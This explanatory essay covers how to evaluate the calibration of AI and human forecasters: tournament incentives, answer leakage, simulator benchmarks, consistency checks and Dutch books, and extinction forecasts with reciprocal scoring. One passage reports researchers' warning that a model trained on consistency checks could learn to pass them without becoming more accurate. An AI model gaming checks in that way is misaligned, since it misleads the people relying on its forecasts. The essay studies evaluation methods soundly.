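Good Judgment's best example of human skill shows how little one success proves. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and an AI system's fluctuated below 90%. The Fed did cut rates. If the market's probability was 92%, this outcome favours the superforecasters over the market by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.92, or about 1.09. Ten such successes would raise the ratio only to about 2.3.

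### Tournaments that reward gambles

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a forecaster who wants to come first has a reason to gamble. Their example is a set of questions about American politics in 2025, asked in 2023, when each party had an even chance of winning the presidency. A forecaster can pick one winner and answer every question as if that result were certain, which has an even chance of doing very well or failing completely.

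In a simple example, 40 questions all depend on the same toss-up election. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who says 99.9% gets a score near 0 or near 1, which is worse on average but has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. Against ten gamblers who each pick a side at random, the honest forecaster will almost never finish first. Proper scoring rules give honest forecasts the best expected score, but a prize for first place alone can favor extreme forecasts, because a bot that comes last wins no less than one that comes in the middle.

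The winning gambler also has 40 forecasts at 99.9%, all of them right. If the questions were independent, guessing would produce such a record about once in a trillion attempts. Because they all depend on one election, guessing produces it half the time. Metaculus gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes may be correlated, and covering many subjects also helps. But auditors who look only at the top of a leaderboard will find a higher proportion of lucky gamblers there than among all forecasters.

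Researchers who can't wait for outcomes often backtest a model by asking it about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. For example, suppose a researcher in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, which she would have done in 2026. The researcher can already know the answer only if she died before then, so the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another revealed their answers in a similar way. Search engines can also reveal answers, because their date filters let through pages that were updated later.

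These leaks distort calibration results most at extreme probabilities, because a model can be sure of a leaked answer. Suppose a backtest has 1,000 questions, 38 of which leak, and a model gives 99.9% to its answers on those 38 and to 12 genuine forecasts. If one of the 12 is wrong, the failure rate among near-certain forecasts appears to be 2% (1 in 50), but the rate among the genuine ones is 8% (1 in 12).

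### When better models made worse forecasts

Most benchmarks for AI forecasters ask yes-or-no questions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) found that this can hide errors in the tail. It tested language models on FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. The models read a report on a game in progress and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's population or treasury. Some questions asked whether a quantity would pass a threshold, and others asked for five percentiles of its future value.

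The researchers compared the models' forecasting accuracy with their rank on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure. The rank correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when more capable models tend to forecast better. For the longest forecasts, it was +0.45 on yes-or-no questions under the Brier score but −0.42 on percentiles under the CRPS, which scores the whole distribution. The sign also reversed when the researchers derived yes-or-no forecasts from the same percentiles, so the format of the questions was not the cause.

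The large penalties came from the 90th percentile forecasts. More capable models detected fast growth and extrapolated it further, so their upper estimates were far too high when the growth ended. For example, suppose an epidemic falls from 1,000 cases a week to 500, after one model put its 90th percentile at 5,000 and another put it at 500,000. If both gave the same probability that cases would exceed 1,000, they get the same Brier score on that question. But the penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot, so it is 450 for the first model and nearly 50,000 for the second.

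Two kinds of artificial data support this explanation. The correlation was −0.62 on simulated epidemics, which grew exponentially until a public health measure stopped them, and +0.61 on series that grew in a straight line and then fell. The reversal also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, although the researchers had picked these cases because the trend broke. For measles, they used 1,339 seasons of state records from 1928 to 1962 without selecting for a break in the trend. The correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

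However, the models were given the measles figures without any context. When Merrill and colleagues added one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation at twenty weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models they could compare. Someone who wanted a real forecast would mention the disease. Hints like this did not always help. One model received a similarly general hint about a price series, which came from Brazil in the late 1980s. Its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

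The FreeCiv result has not held up well. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used the game again in September with newer models and different questions, and the more capable models made better percentile forecasts at every distance, with an overall correlation of +0.59. The May paper therefore supports the claim that yes-or-no scores can miss large errors in the tail better than it supports the claim that capable models generally make such errors.

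### Replaying a city a thousand times

ForecastBench-Sim's main advance is that it supplies true probabilities. Researchers can pause a simulated world, copy it and run it forward again with new random numbers, which they can't do with a real city. Lee and colleagues did this with Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They ran 15 cities with no mayor, paused each after 20 and 30 game years, and replayed it 1,000 times from each point. If a nuclear meltdown occurs within ten years in 12 of the 1,000 replays, its probability is about 1.2%.

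The researchers could then compare each forecast with a probability instead of a single outcome, which makes a large difference for rare events. With an average probability of 1.5%, 940 questions would produce about 14 events if each had one outcome, whereas replaying each question 1,000 times produces about 14,000.

Each of 24 language models read a text report on the paused city, including its recent history and past disasters, and answered 25 yes-or-no questions for each of four periods, from three to ten years. They included whether an aircraft would crash, whether the city would have two or more earthquakes and whether its population would halve. That gave 3,000 questions per model, which Lee and colleagues sorted by true probability:

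| True probability | Questions |
|---|---|
| No occurrence in 1,000 replays | 826 |
| Above 0% and up to 5% | 940 |
| Between 5% and 95% | 983 |
| 95% or more | 251 |

On the 940 rare-event questions, every model's average forecast was too high, ranging from 5% to 30% when the true average was 1.5%. The main score was the excess log score, measured here in bits, which is zero if a model gives exactly the true probability every time. At a true probability of 1.5%, a forecast of 5% has an excess score of about 0.03 bits, and a forecast of 30% has one of about 0.42 bits.

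| Forecast | Excess bits | Models that did better |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0.035 | 0 of 24 |
| Best model (GPT-5.5) | 0.048 | – |
| Base rate for the same question in other cities | 0.124 | 16 of 24 |
| One base rate for all questions | 0.214 | 20 of 24 |

None of the models beat a constant forecast of 5%. The more capable models overestimated the probabilities by less, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between capability and average forecast.

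These models were too cautious, giving too little probability to the likely outcome. The models that Wang audited on examination questions were overconfident, so a correction that suited one kind of question would make predictions on the other worse.

### Choosing questions by their true probability

Much of the apparent caution may come from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. They selected rare events by true probability, which depends on everything in the paused simulation, but the models received only the report, which leaves out some details of the map.

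If two cities' reports look the same but the chance of a flood is 1% in one and 19% in the other, a forecaster who can't tell them apart should say 10% for both. Over many such pairs, the forecaster would be perfectly calibrated. But when questions are grouped by their true probability, only the first city's counts as a rare event. The forecaster therefore seems to overestimate the risk of rare events tenfold and to underestimate the risk on questions of middling probability.

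This resembles the forecaster's dilemma. Lee and colleagues mention that problem and avoid its usual form by choosing questions before drawing any outcome, so a lucky or unlucky replay can't affect the choice. Their method does not remove the effect of missing information. A calibration check would sort the questions by forecast, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of FreeCiv that sorting by true probability does not measure calibration.

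Their baselines show how much the choice matters. The base rate from other cities scores 0.124 bits on the rare-event questions, but 0.005 if it averages only over questions already known to be rare. The constant forecast of 5% has a similar advantage, because 5% is the upper limit that defined the set, and a forecaster who didn't know the limit would have had no reason to choose it.

In FreeCiv, as expected, the models' forecasts were too high for rare events and too low for events of middling probability. On 300 rare-event questions, their average forecast was 21%, while the true average was 2%. On questions of middling probability, they averaged 31% when the true figure was 50%. The base rate, which is not subject to psychological bias, was also too high on the rare events, averaging 17%.

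Selection can't fully explain the poor scores on rare events. The events in all 3,000 Micropolis questions had an average probability of about 18%. A forecaster who ignored the report and always answered 18% would have scored 0.214 bits on the rare events, and four models did worse. Missing information doesn't always explain poor scores either. In the benchmark's third simulator, an epidemic model, the report contained enough information to run a standard set of equations by hand, and only 7 of 24 models beat those equations. For the best models in Micropolis, though, the scores don't show whether the models were too cautious or had reasonable doubt about which events were rare.

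The evidence for a link with capability is stronger. More capable models still did better, with a correlation of 0.80, when Lee and colleagues scored all 3,000 questions together so that selection could not affect the result. These models may have known more about the game, learned more from the report or been less biased.

### Quick answers, fifty at a time

Lee and colleagues requested each model's lowest reasoning setting, where it offered one, and put 50 yes-or-no questions in each prompt, so the results reflect fast answers from models that could do much more. When they tried a higher setting with seven models on 200 FreeCiv questions, five improved slightly, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. None of those questions concerned rare events, so the test doesn't show whether more reasoning would reduce the overestimates. An AI agent with access to the game's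 public code might run its own replays instead.

The size of the bias also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. In Micropolis, the prompt told models that the Brier score would apply, but the researchers scored the rare events in bits. Both rules reward honesty, but under the Brier score, the choice between 1% and 5% can worsen a model's score on a rare event by at most 0.0025. Lee and colleagues have not tested whether models respond to the rule they are told about. The prompt also asked models not to answer exactly 0 or 1 unless they were absolutely sure.

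The 940 questions are also not independent. They come from 25 templates applied to 15 cities, and some disasters in the game strike at a fixed background rate everywhere. A model that gets the earthquake rate wrong will repeat the error across cities. The ranking of similar models may therefore depend on a few such estimates.

### Probabilities below one in a thousand

With 1,000 replays, the smallest nonzero probability the researchers can estimate is 0.1%. An event whose true probability is 0.1% has a 37% chance of never occurring in the replays, in which case the researchers leave it out of the rare-event set. If the true probability is 0.01%, they will leave the event out nine times in ten. When they do include it, their estimate will be 0.1% or more, which is at least ten times too high.

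The main result therefore excludes the most extreme cases. By the rule of three, each of the 826 events that never occurred could still have a probability of up to about 0.3%. A model might have been right to give one of them a probability of one in a million, but Lee and colleagues would have scored that forecast as 0.1%, as they do every forecast below 0.1%. They also left out the 251 events with a probability of 95% or more. Their finding that models overestimate rare events concerns probabilities of a few per cent, so it can't show whether a forecast of 99.9% can be trusted.

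More replays would fix part of this with little computation. Simulating ten game years takes about 0.11 seconds on one processor core. In about three hours per paused city, a hundred thousand replays would measure a probability of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value. For a probability of one in a million, the same relative precision takes 100 million replays, or three hours on 1,000 cores. No real-world tournament can replay events to measure their true probabilities, and few tests of rare events on language models have come close to doing so.

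### From simulated cities to measles

Knowing the true probability in a game is useful only if models make the same mistakes there as in the real world. Lee and colleagues offer one direct comparison, of a different failure from the one in Micropolis. Outcomes should exceed a model's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time. In FreeCiv, outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time on average for forecasts 150 turns ahead. In historical measles records, the figure was 82% for forecasts twenty weeks ahead, and the rate was above 25% for all 28 models tested.

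The models gave too little probability to high numbers both in a game and in real data, and on a smaller set of measles seasons they still did so when they were told what they were forecasting. In Micropolis, they gave too much probability to unusual events, and a model can have both faults. Because a 75th percentile is far from an extreme probability, the measles result is no reason to think that a model that assigns 5% to a 1.5% risk in Micropolis would overstate the risk of a bank failure by the same factor.

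It also seems to conflict with the paper from May, which three of the same researchers based on the same 1,339 seasons. Merrill and colleagues blamed upper percentiles that were too high, while Lee and colleagues found them too low. Both findings can be true if the errors differ greatly in size. If a model's upper percentile is slightly too low in eight seasons out of ten and a thousand times too high in the other two, outcomes will exceed it 80% of the time, but the two large errors will dominate the average score. As with heavy rain, counting how often outcomes exceed a threshold is a separate test from measuring how far they miss it.

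Leaderboards provide indirect evidence that forecasting skill transfers from simulators to live questions. Models that score well in the three simulators also tend to rank high in FutureEval, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation with ForecastBench is only 0.37. Much of this agreement may reflect general ability. After Lee and colleagues adjust for the capability index, the correlations fall to 0.59 for FutureEval and −0.25 for ForecastBench, and the margins of error on both include zero. The rankings also combine all kinds of questions, so they provide little evidence about forecasts of rare events.

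Lee and colleagues suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, which can provide an almost unlimited supply of rare events with known probabilities. They have not yet tested whether what a model learns there carries over to real questions. The risk of miscalibration on real questions is clearest at extreme probabilities, where a model that learned in Micropolis to cut its 5% forecasts to 1.5% might do the same when 5% was right, and it would take hundreds of resolved forecasts to notice the error.

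## Consistency checks, which need no outcomes

If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast is wrong, and we can tell before the election. A consistency check like this needs only the predictor's own answers to related questions, whereas most of the methods described so far need outcomes, known true probabilities or a trusted second predictor. It therefore works on forecasts that will not resolve for decades and on predictors that are better than the people checking them.

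### Rules that people can state

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that people can't judge a superhuman answer on its merits but can often state a rule that the right answers must obey. For example, if Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, its chance of getting through the group stage must be at least 50%. A predictor that breaks the rule has given at least one wrong answer, but the rule doesn't show which.

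They first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They looked for pairs of positions that should have the same rating. For example, if a player has only one legal move, playing that move can't change the expected result. Rotating the board doesn't change it either if there are no pawns and nobody can castle.

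| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | Rating changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move, then estimated them at 0% after that move. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by only a factor of three to seven. An algorithm that evolved positions to make the contradiction as large as possible found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, so a low failure rate on random positions can be misleading.

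The next test used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, language models that are now long out of date. The table shows how often their forecasts strongly violated a rule, meaning that the violation score was above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 175 | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 104 | 31% | 13% |
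| Sports records and running totals move in one direction over time | 50 | 42% | 16% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 51 | 69% | 59% |

Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex rules such as Bayes' rule may keep exposing errors as models improve. But part of the difference between these and simpler rules comes from how the researchers scored violations. They took a square root when scoring Bayes' rule, so a gap of four percentage points counted as a strong violation. For an event and its opposite, the sum of the two probabilities had to differ from 100% by 20 points.

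Consistency checks can also test legal decisions, where some outcomes never become known because nobody learns whether a suspect held in jail would have committed another crime. In one test, GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects, using each suspect's original criminal record and ten altered versions of it. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

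### Ten checks on forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed the forecasting test into a benchmark. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, and had a language model combine them into related sets. The answers to each set must satisfy one of ten rules:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 100% |
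| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A |
| And | "A and B" is no more probable than either, and at least A + B − 100% |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as probable as either, and at most A + B |
| And-or | A + B = "A or B" + "A and B" |
| But | "A or B" = A + "B but not A" |
| Conditional | A × "B if A" = "A and B" |
| Double conditional | A × "B if A" × "C if A and B" = "A, B and C" |
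| Expected evidence | A = the average of "A if B" and "A if not B", weighted by the chances of B and "not B" |

The forecaster has to answer each question separately. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a language model that sees all the options together can make its probabilities add up by simple arithmetic.

### What a trader could earn from a contradiction

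A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance of winning on one run and 50% on the next is not seriously flawed, so consistency checks should measure how large a contradiction is. The arbitrage metric measures this as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

The forecaster acts as a market maker whose prices are its probabilities. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p receives ln(p/p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it does not. This payoff equals the improvement in the log score from replacing p₀ with p.

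Suppose the forecaster gives 70% to one wording of a question and 40% to another wording of the same question. The trader moves both prices to the same p and earns

- ln(p/0.7) + ln(p/0.4) if the event happens
- ln((1 − p)/0.3) + ln((1 − p)/0.6) if it does not

The first amount rises with p and the second falls, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. There the odds p/(1 − p) are √(0.7/0.3 × 0.4/0.6), or about 1.25, which makes p 55.5%. The trader then earns 0.095 whatever happens. For any two forecasts a and b of the same event, the profit is

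−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

The formula also works for negation if b is 100% minus the forecast for "not A". Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more, which is about what a trader could earn from a forecaster who gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

The second measure, the frequentist metric, compares the contradiction with random noise. It imagines a forecaster who runs a good simulation of the world n times and reports how often the event happened, much as researchers replayed the simulated cities. Each estimate then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts a and b, the metric is

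|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The 0.001 avoids division by zero. The researchers set n at 400 and allow 2.58 standard errors, so a check fails above 2.58/√400, or 0.129.

### Do contradictions predict errors?

Paleka and colleagues compared these measures with the Brier scores of at most 14 forecasters, all based on models from 2024 such as GPT-4o. Forecasters with more contradictions tended to have worse scores. With all ten checks combined, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the metric and the set of questions. The conditional check had the strongest correlation, at 0.69 to 0.92. The negation check correlated at 0.60 or more on questions from forecasting websites, but negatively on questions from news articles.

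With so few forecasters and so many checks, some high correlations will occur by chance. Part of the link also reflects general ability, since the models' error rates on college-level MMLU questions, which have nothing to do with forecasting, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets. Errors near 0% and 100% barely change the Brier score, so these correlations are weak evidence about extreme probabilities.

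The researchers then tried replacing GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's prices, such as 55.5% in the example. They applied the correction up to four times in succession. These are the results on news questions after four corrections:

| Correction | Average arbitrage profit on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.026 | 0.175 |
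| Negation and paraphrase | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation cut the profit on the negation check from 0.036 to 0.004, but it more than doubled the profit on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Two of the other corrections improved accuracy slightly, though the researchers do not consider the improvement reliable.

The trader's profit guarantees a better log score only for the related questions taken together. In the example, if the event happens, lowering the 70% forecast to 55.5% makes it worse, and all the improvement comes from the forecast for the other wording. If a model handles ordinary questions better than negated ones, correcting one against the other will tend to make the better forecast worse.

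Yuan, Alur and colleagues avoided this problem in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) by using the reasons behind each forecast. They trained a small language model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions, then revise the forecasts. On 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, this improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Forecasts on negated questions improved by 20%, which suggests they were worse to begin with.

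The small model also learned from the outcomes of past questions, so the result doesn't show that consistency alone makes forecasts more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues had a language model reconcile the forecasts without this training, it removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse.

### Checks on newer models

A forecaster can pass all ten checks and still contradict itself in other ways. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes an exhaustive test based on a 1937 theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it fits some probability distribution, if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. A computer can search for the most profitable Dutch book with linear programming, a standard optimisation method. If none exists,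 no other test of the same answers can find a contradiction.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran this test on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and forecast the next day's return in 14 separate prompts. In one case, the forecasts were 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise and 81.67% for one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. The most profitable bets against these forecasts earn 1.1% of the total stake, so removing the contradiction requires changing at least one forecast by at least 1.1 percentage points.

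The models' averages ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some of the models' training data may cover the test dates, and a model that had memorized the outcomes would be both consistent and accurate.

Contradictions also depended on how the researchers asked. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability is around 70%, increased GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions by up to a factor of ten. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all of them, as expected if the model can do the arithmetic. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. The average contradiction was 0.7 to 0.8 points. They could report this in 2026, even though the first of those days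 is in 2027.

Training on outcomes removes some contradictions but can add others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions drawn from the news, then ran the ten checks on its forecasts of events up to 2028. The average arbitrage profit fell by 15%. It fell by 75% on the "and" check but rose by 46% on the negation check.

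Improving calibration doesn't necessarily remove contradictions either. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and that common methods for improving calibration left such contradictions unchanged.

### Three answers near certainty

Suppose a forecaster gives A a 99.9% chance and B a 99.9% chance. Whether or not the events are related, the chance that at least one of them doesn't happen can't exceed 0.1% + 0.1% = 0.2%, so "A and B" must get at least 99.8%. If the forecaster gives it 99%, that is only 0.8 percentage points too low, but it implies a 1% chance of failure, five times the maximum.

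If the 99% probability that A and B both hold is correct, at least one of them must have a failure probability of 0.5% or more, five times the stated 0.1%. Telling 0.1% from 0.5% by counting outcomes would take about 800 resolved forecasts. Comparing the three answers is enough to show that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

Yet this forecaster would pass on both of Paleka and colleagues' metrics. Its arbitrage profit is about 0.003, against a limit of 0.01, and its frequentist metric is 0.070, against a limit of 0.129. It would fail only if it gave "A and B" less than about 98%, which implies a failure rate ten times the maximum. Both metrics are more sensitive near 0% and 100% than in the middle, but the researchers chose limits that suit forecasts near 50%. The frequentist limit is based on the random noise in a simulation run 400 times, which is too coarse a standard for a failure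 rate of 0.1%, because 400 runs would usually contain no failures. If the limit were based on 1,400 or more runs, the forecaster would fail the frequentist check.

Tolerances in percentage points hide the error even more. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives this contradiction a size of 0.27 points. It gives the same size to a forecaster who says 75% for A, 75% for B and 49.2% for "A and B", when the lowest consistent probability for "A and B" is 50%. That forecaster implies a failure rate of 50.8% when the maximum is 50%, which hardly matters. An auditor interested in extreme probabilities should instead divide the implied failure rate by the allowed maximum, which gives 5 in the first case and 1.02 in the second.

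A stricter tolerance makes the wording of the questions more important. A forecast of 99% for "A and B" may be consistent with forecasts of 99.9% for A and for B if its deadline is a week earlier than theirs. Yuan and colleagues had one language model write related questions and another screen them, then checked 50 sets of each type by hand. They found no mistakes, but by the exact version of the rule of three, up to 5.8% of the sets of each type could be faulty. Real contradictions among forecasts of 99.9% may be rarer than faulty sets, so people would need to read the questions behind each apparent contradiction.

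Combining many events makes the error easier to see. If a forecaster gives each of 100 bridges a 99.9% chance of surviving the year, consistency requires it to give at least a 90% chance that all of them survive. An answer of 60% is 30 points too low, which is more than any reasonable tolerance would allow. But a model that multiplies the 100 probabilities together will pass, even if 99.9% is wrong for every bridge.

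### Risks that add up over time

The same approach works for one risk over many years. If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, its chance of happening within ten years is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996

or about 1%. A forecaster who gives 0.1% for each year and also 0.1% for the decade has understated the ten-year risk tenfold, or overstated the yearly risks. The gap is again less than one percentage point.

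The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, so an auditor shouldn't extrapolate from one year. A forecaster who gives 0.1% for next year and 5% for the decade may expect the risk to grow. For an event that can happen only once, the auditor can ask for the chance that it happens in each of the ten years. Those probabilities must add up to the chance for the decade, whether the risk rises or falls.

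### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every check and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, which is perfectly coherent. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase, but fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

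The checks can also miss the error that matters most at extreme probabilities. Suppose A and B each have a true failure rate of 1% and never fail together, so the chance that one of them fails is 2%. A forecaster who divides every failure rate by ten gives 0.1%, 0.1% and 0.2%. These answers are consistent, and they remain so however many events and combinations the auditor adds. The forecaster's distribution is a mixture that puts 10% weight on the true distribution and 90% on one in which nothing ever fails, and a mixture of two coherent distributions is always coherent.

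By de Finetti's theorem, answers that allow no Dutch book fit some probability distribution, but its probabilities may be far from the frequencies of real events. Passing consistency checks therefore doesn't establish calibration, which agrees with the earlier proof that no method without labels can certify a language model's calibration.

Training a predictor on the checks can make passing them less meaningful. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model might learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate, as GPT-4o-mini did when they corrected it for negation. They suggest having a second AI system look for new checks that the model is likely to fail. This would make it harder to pass by learning a fixed list of rules, but it would not expose the forecaster who divides every failure rate by ten, because that forecaster's answers don't contradict each other.

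## Forecasts of human extinction by 2100

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by 2100 until the century ends, or at all if humanity dies out. People who decide how much to spend on preventing pandemics or nuclear war still rely on such forecasts, if only implicitly. The largest attempt to collect them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

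### Superforecasters and experts

The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risks. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing other teams' forecasts. They explained their reasoning at each stage, and the institute paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

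The table shows the median forecasts by 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that row's subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
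| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

Superforecasters and experts agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, where the geological past provides a base rate. They disagreed most, in relative terms, on causes with no such record. Over months of argument, the superforecasters' forecast of extinction caused by AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the experts' fell from 6% to 3%, so the experts' figure went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither group materially changed the other's views.

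Even the outcome would do little to settle the disagreement between the superforecasters, who put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the experts, who put it at 6%. Survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05, which is weaker evidence than a single correct forecast of a Federal Reserve rate cut provided. Extinction would favour the experts by six to one, but no one would be alive to record it.

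A prize for accuracy, payable in 2101, would encourage dishonest answers. Proper scoring rules reward honesty because a forecaster who says 0% loses heavily if the event happens. Nobody could collect that penalty after human extinction, so the most profitable answer is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends the method for questions about extinction because the organiser can pay the prizes straight away.

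The method works if forecasters expect the other group to look for the truth, since the truth is then the best guess at what the others will say. But forecasters could also converge on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of the three answers is stable, because whoever deviates from it loses the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number, only 500 million remains stable.

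The paper's general model gives each forecaster a payoff of

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C

where f is the forecast, θ the truth, f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts, and C the cost of the effort. The weights α and π show how much the forecaster cares about the truth and about the prize. The best forecast is an average of what the forecaster believes and what the forecaster expects others to say, weighted by α and π. Karger and colleagues assume that each forecaster receives independent evidence that is right on average. A forecaster's own evidence is then also the best guide to everyone else's answers, so honesty pays, and a larger prize encourages more work.

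This result assumes that the evidence has no shared bias. If everyone's evidence makes the risk look ten times too small, each person still does best by reporting that low estimate, and they all collect the full prize for the same wrong answer. Someone who notices the error has a reason to hide it. For example, a forecaster who believes the risk is 6%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth will say (6 + 9 × 1)/10, or 1.5%.

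Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect bias from one another. However, superforecasters earned those records on questions that resolved within a year or two, and the organiser wants to know whether their skill extends to extinction. The paper also considers private information, such as an article in an obscure language. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, there is a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) that they all miss it. But the prize depends on the team's median, so whoever finds the article must also persuade about half of the team.

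An experiment tested the method on questions with answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast quantities such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases about four weeks ahead. Karger and colleagues randomly told some of them that closeness to the outcome would win prizes, told others that closeness to a panel of superforecasters would, and told the rest that a lottery would decide. Lower scores are better:

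| Basis for the prize | Error of the middle forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on the middle forecasts, and slightly worse across the percentiles (p = 0.03). Neither measure tests the tails. The second measure adds up the squared distances between the outcome and the forecaster's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, which rewards people for putting all five close together, even if that makes the forecast overconfident. The experiment therefore shows that reciprocal scoring motivates people to try on subjects where a skilled panel is likely to be about right, but not what happens when the panel shares a mistake.

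Like the Brier score, a prize based on squared distance barely penalises errors near 0%, where most extinction forecasts lie. An organiser could fix this by measuring distance on a logarithmic scale.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of the risk. This may be because better judges see less danger, or only because people with common opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

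### Accuracy on questions that have resolved

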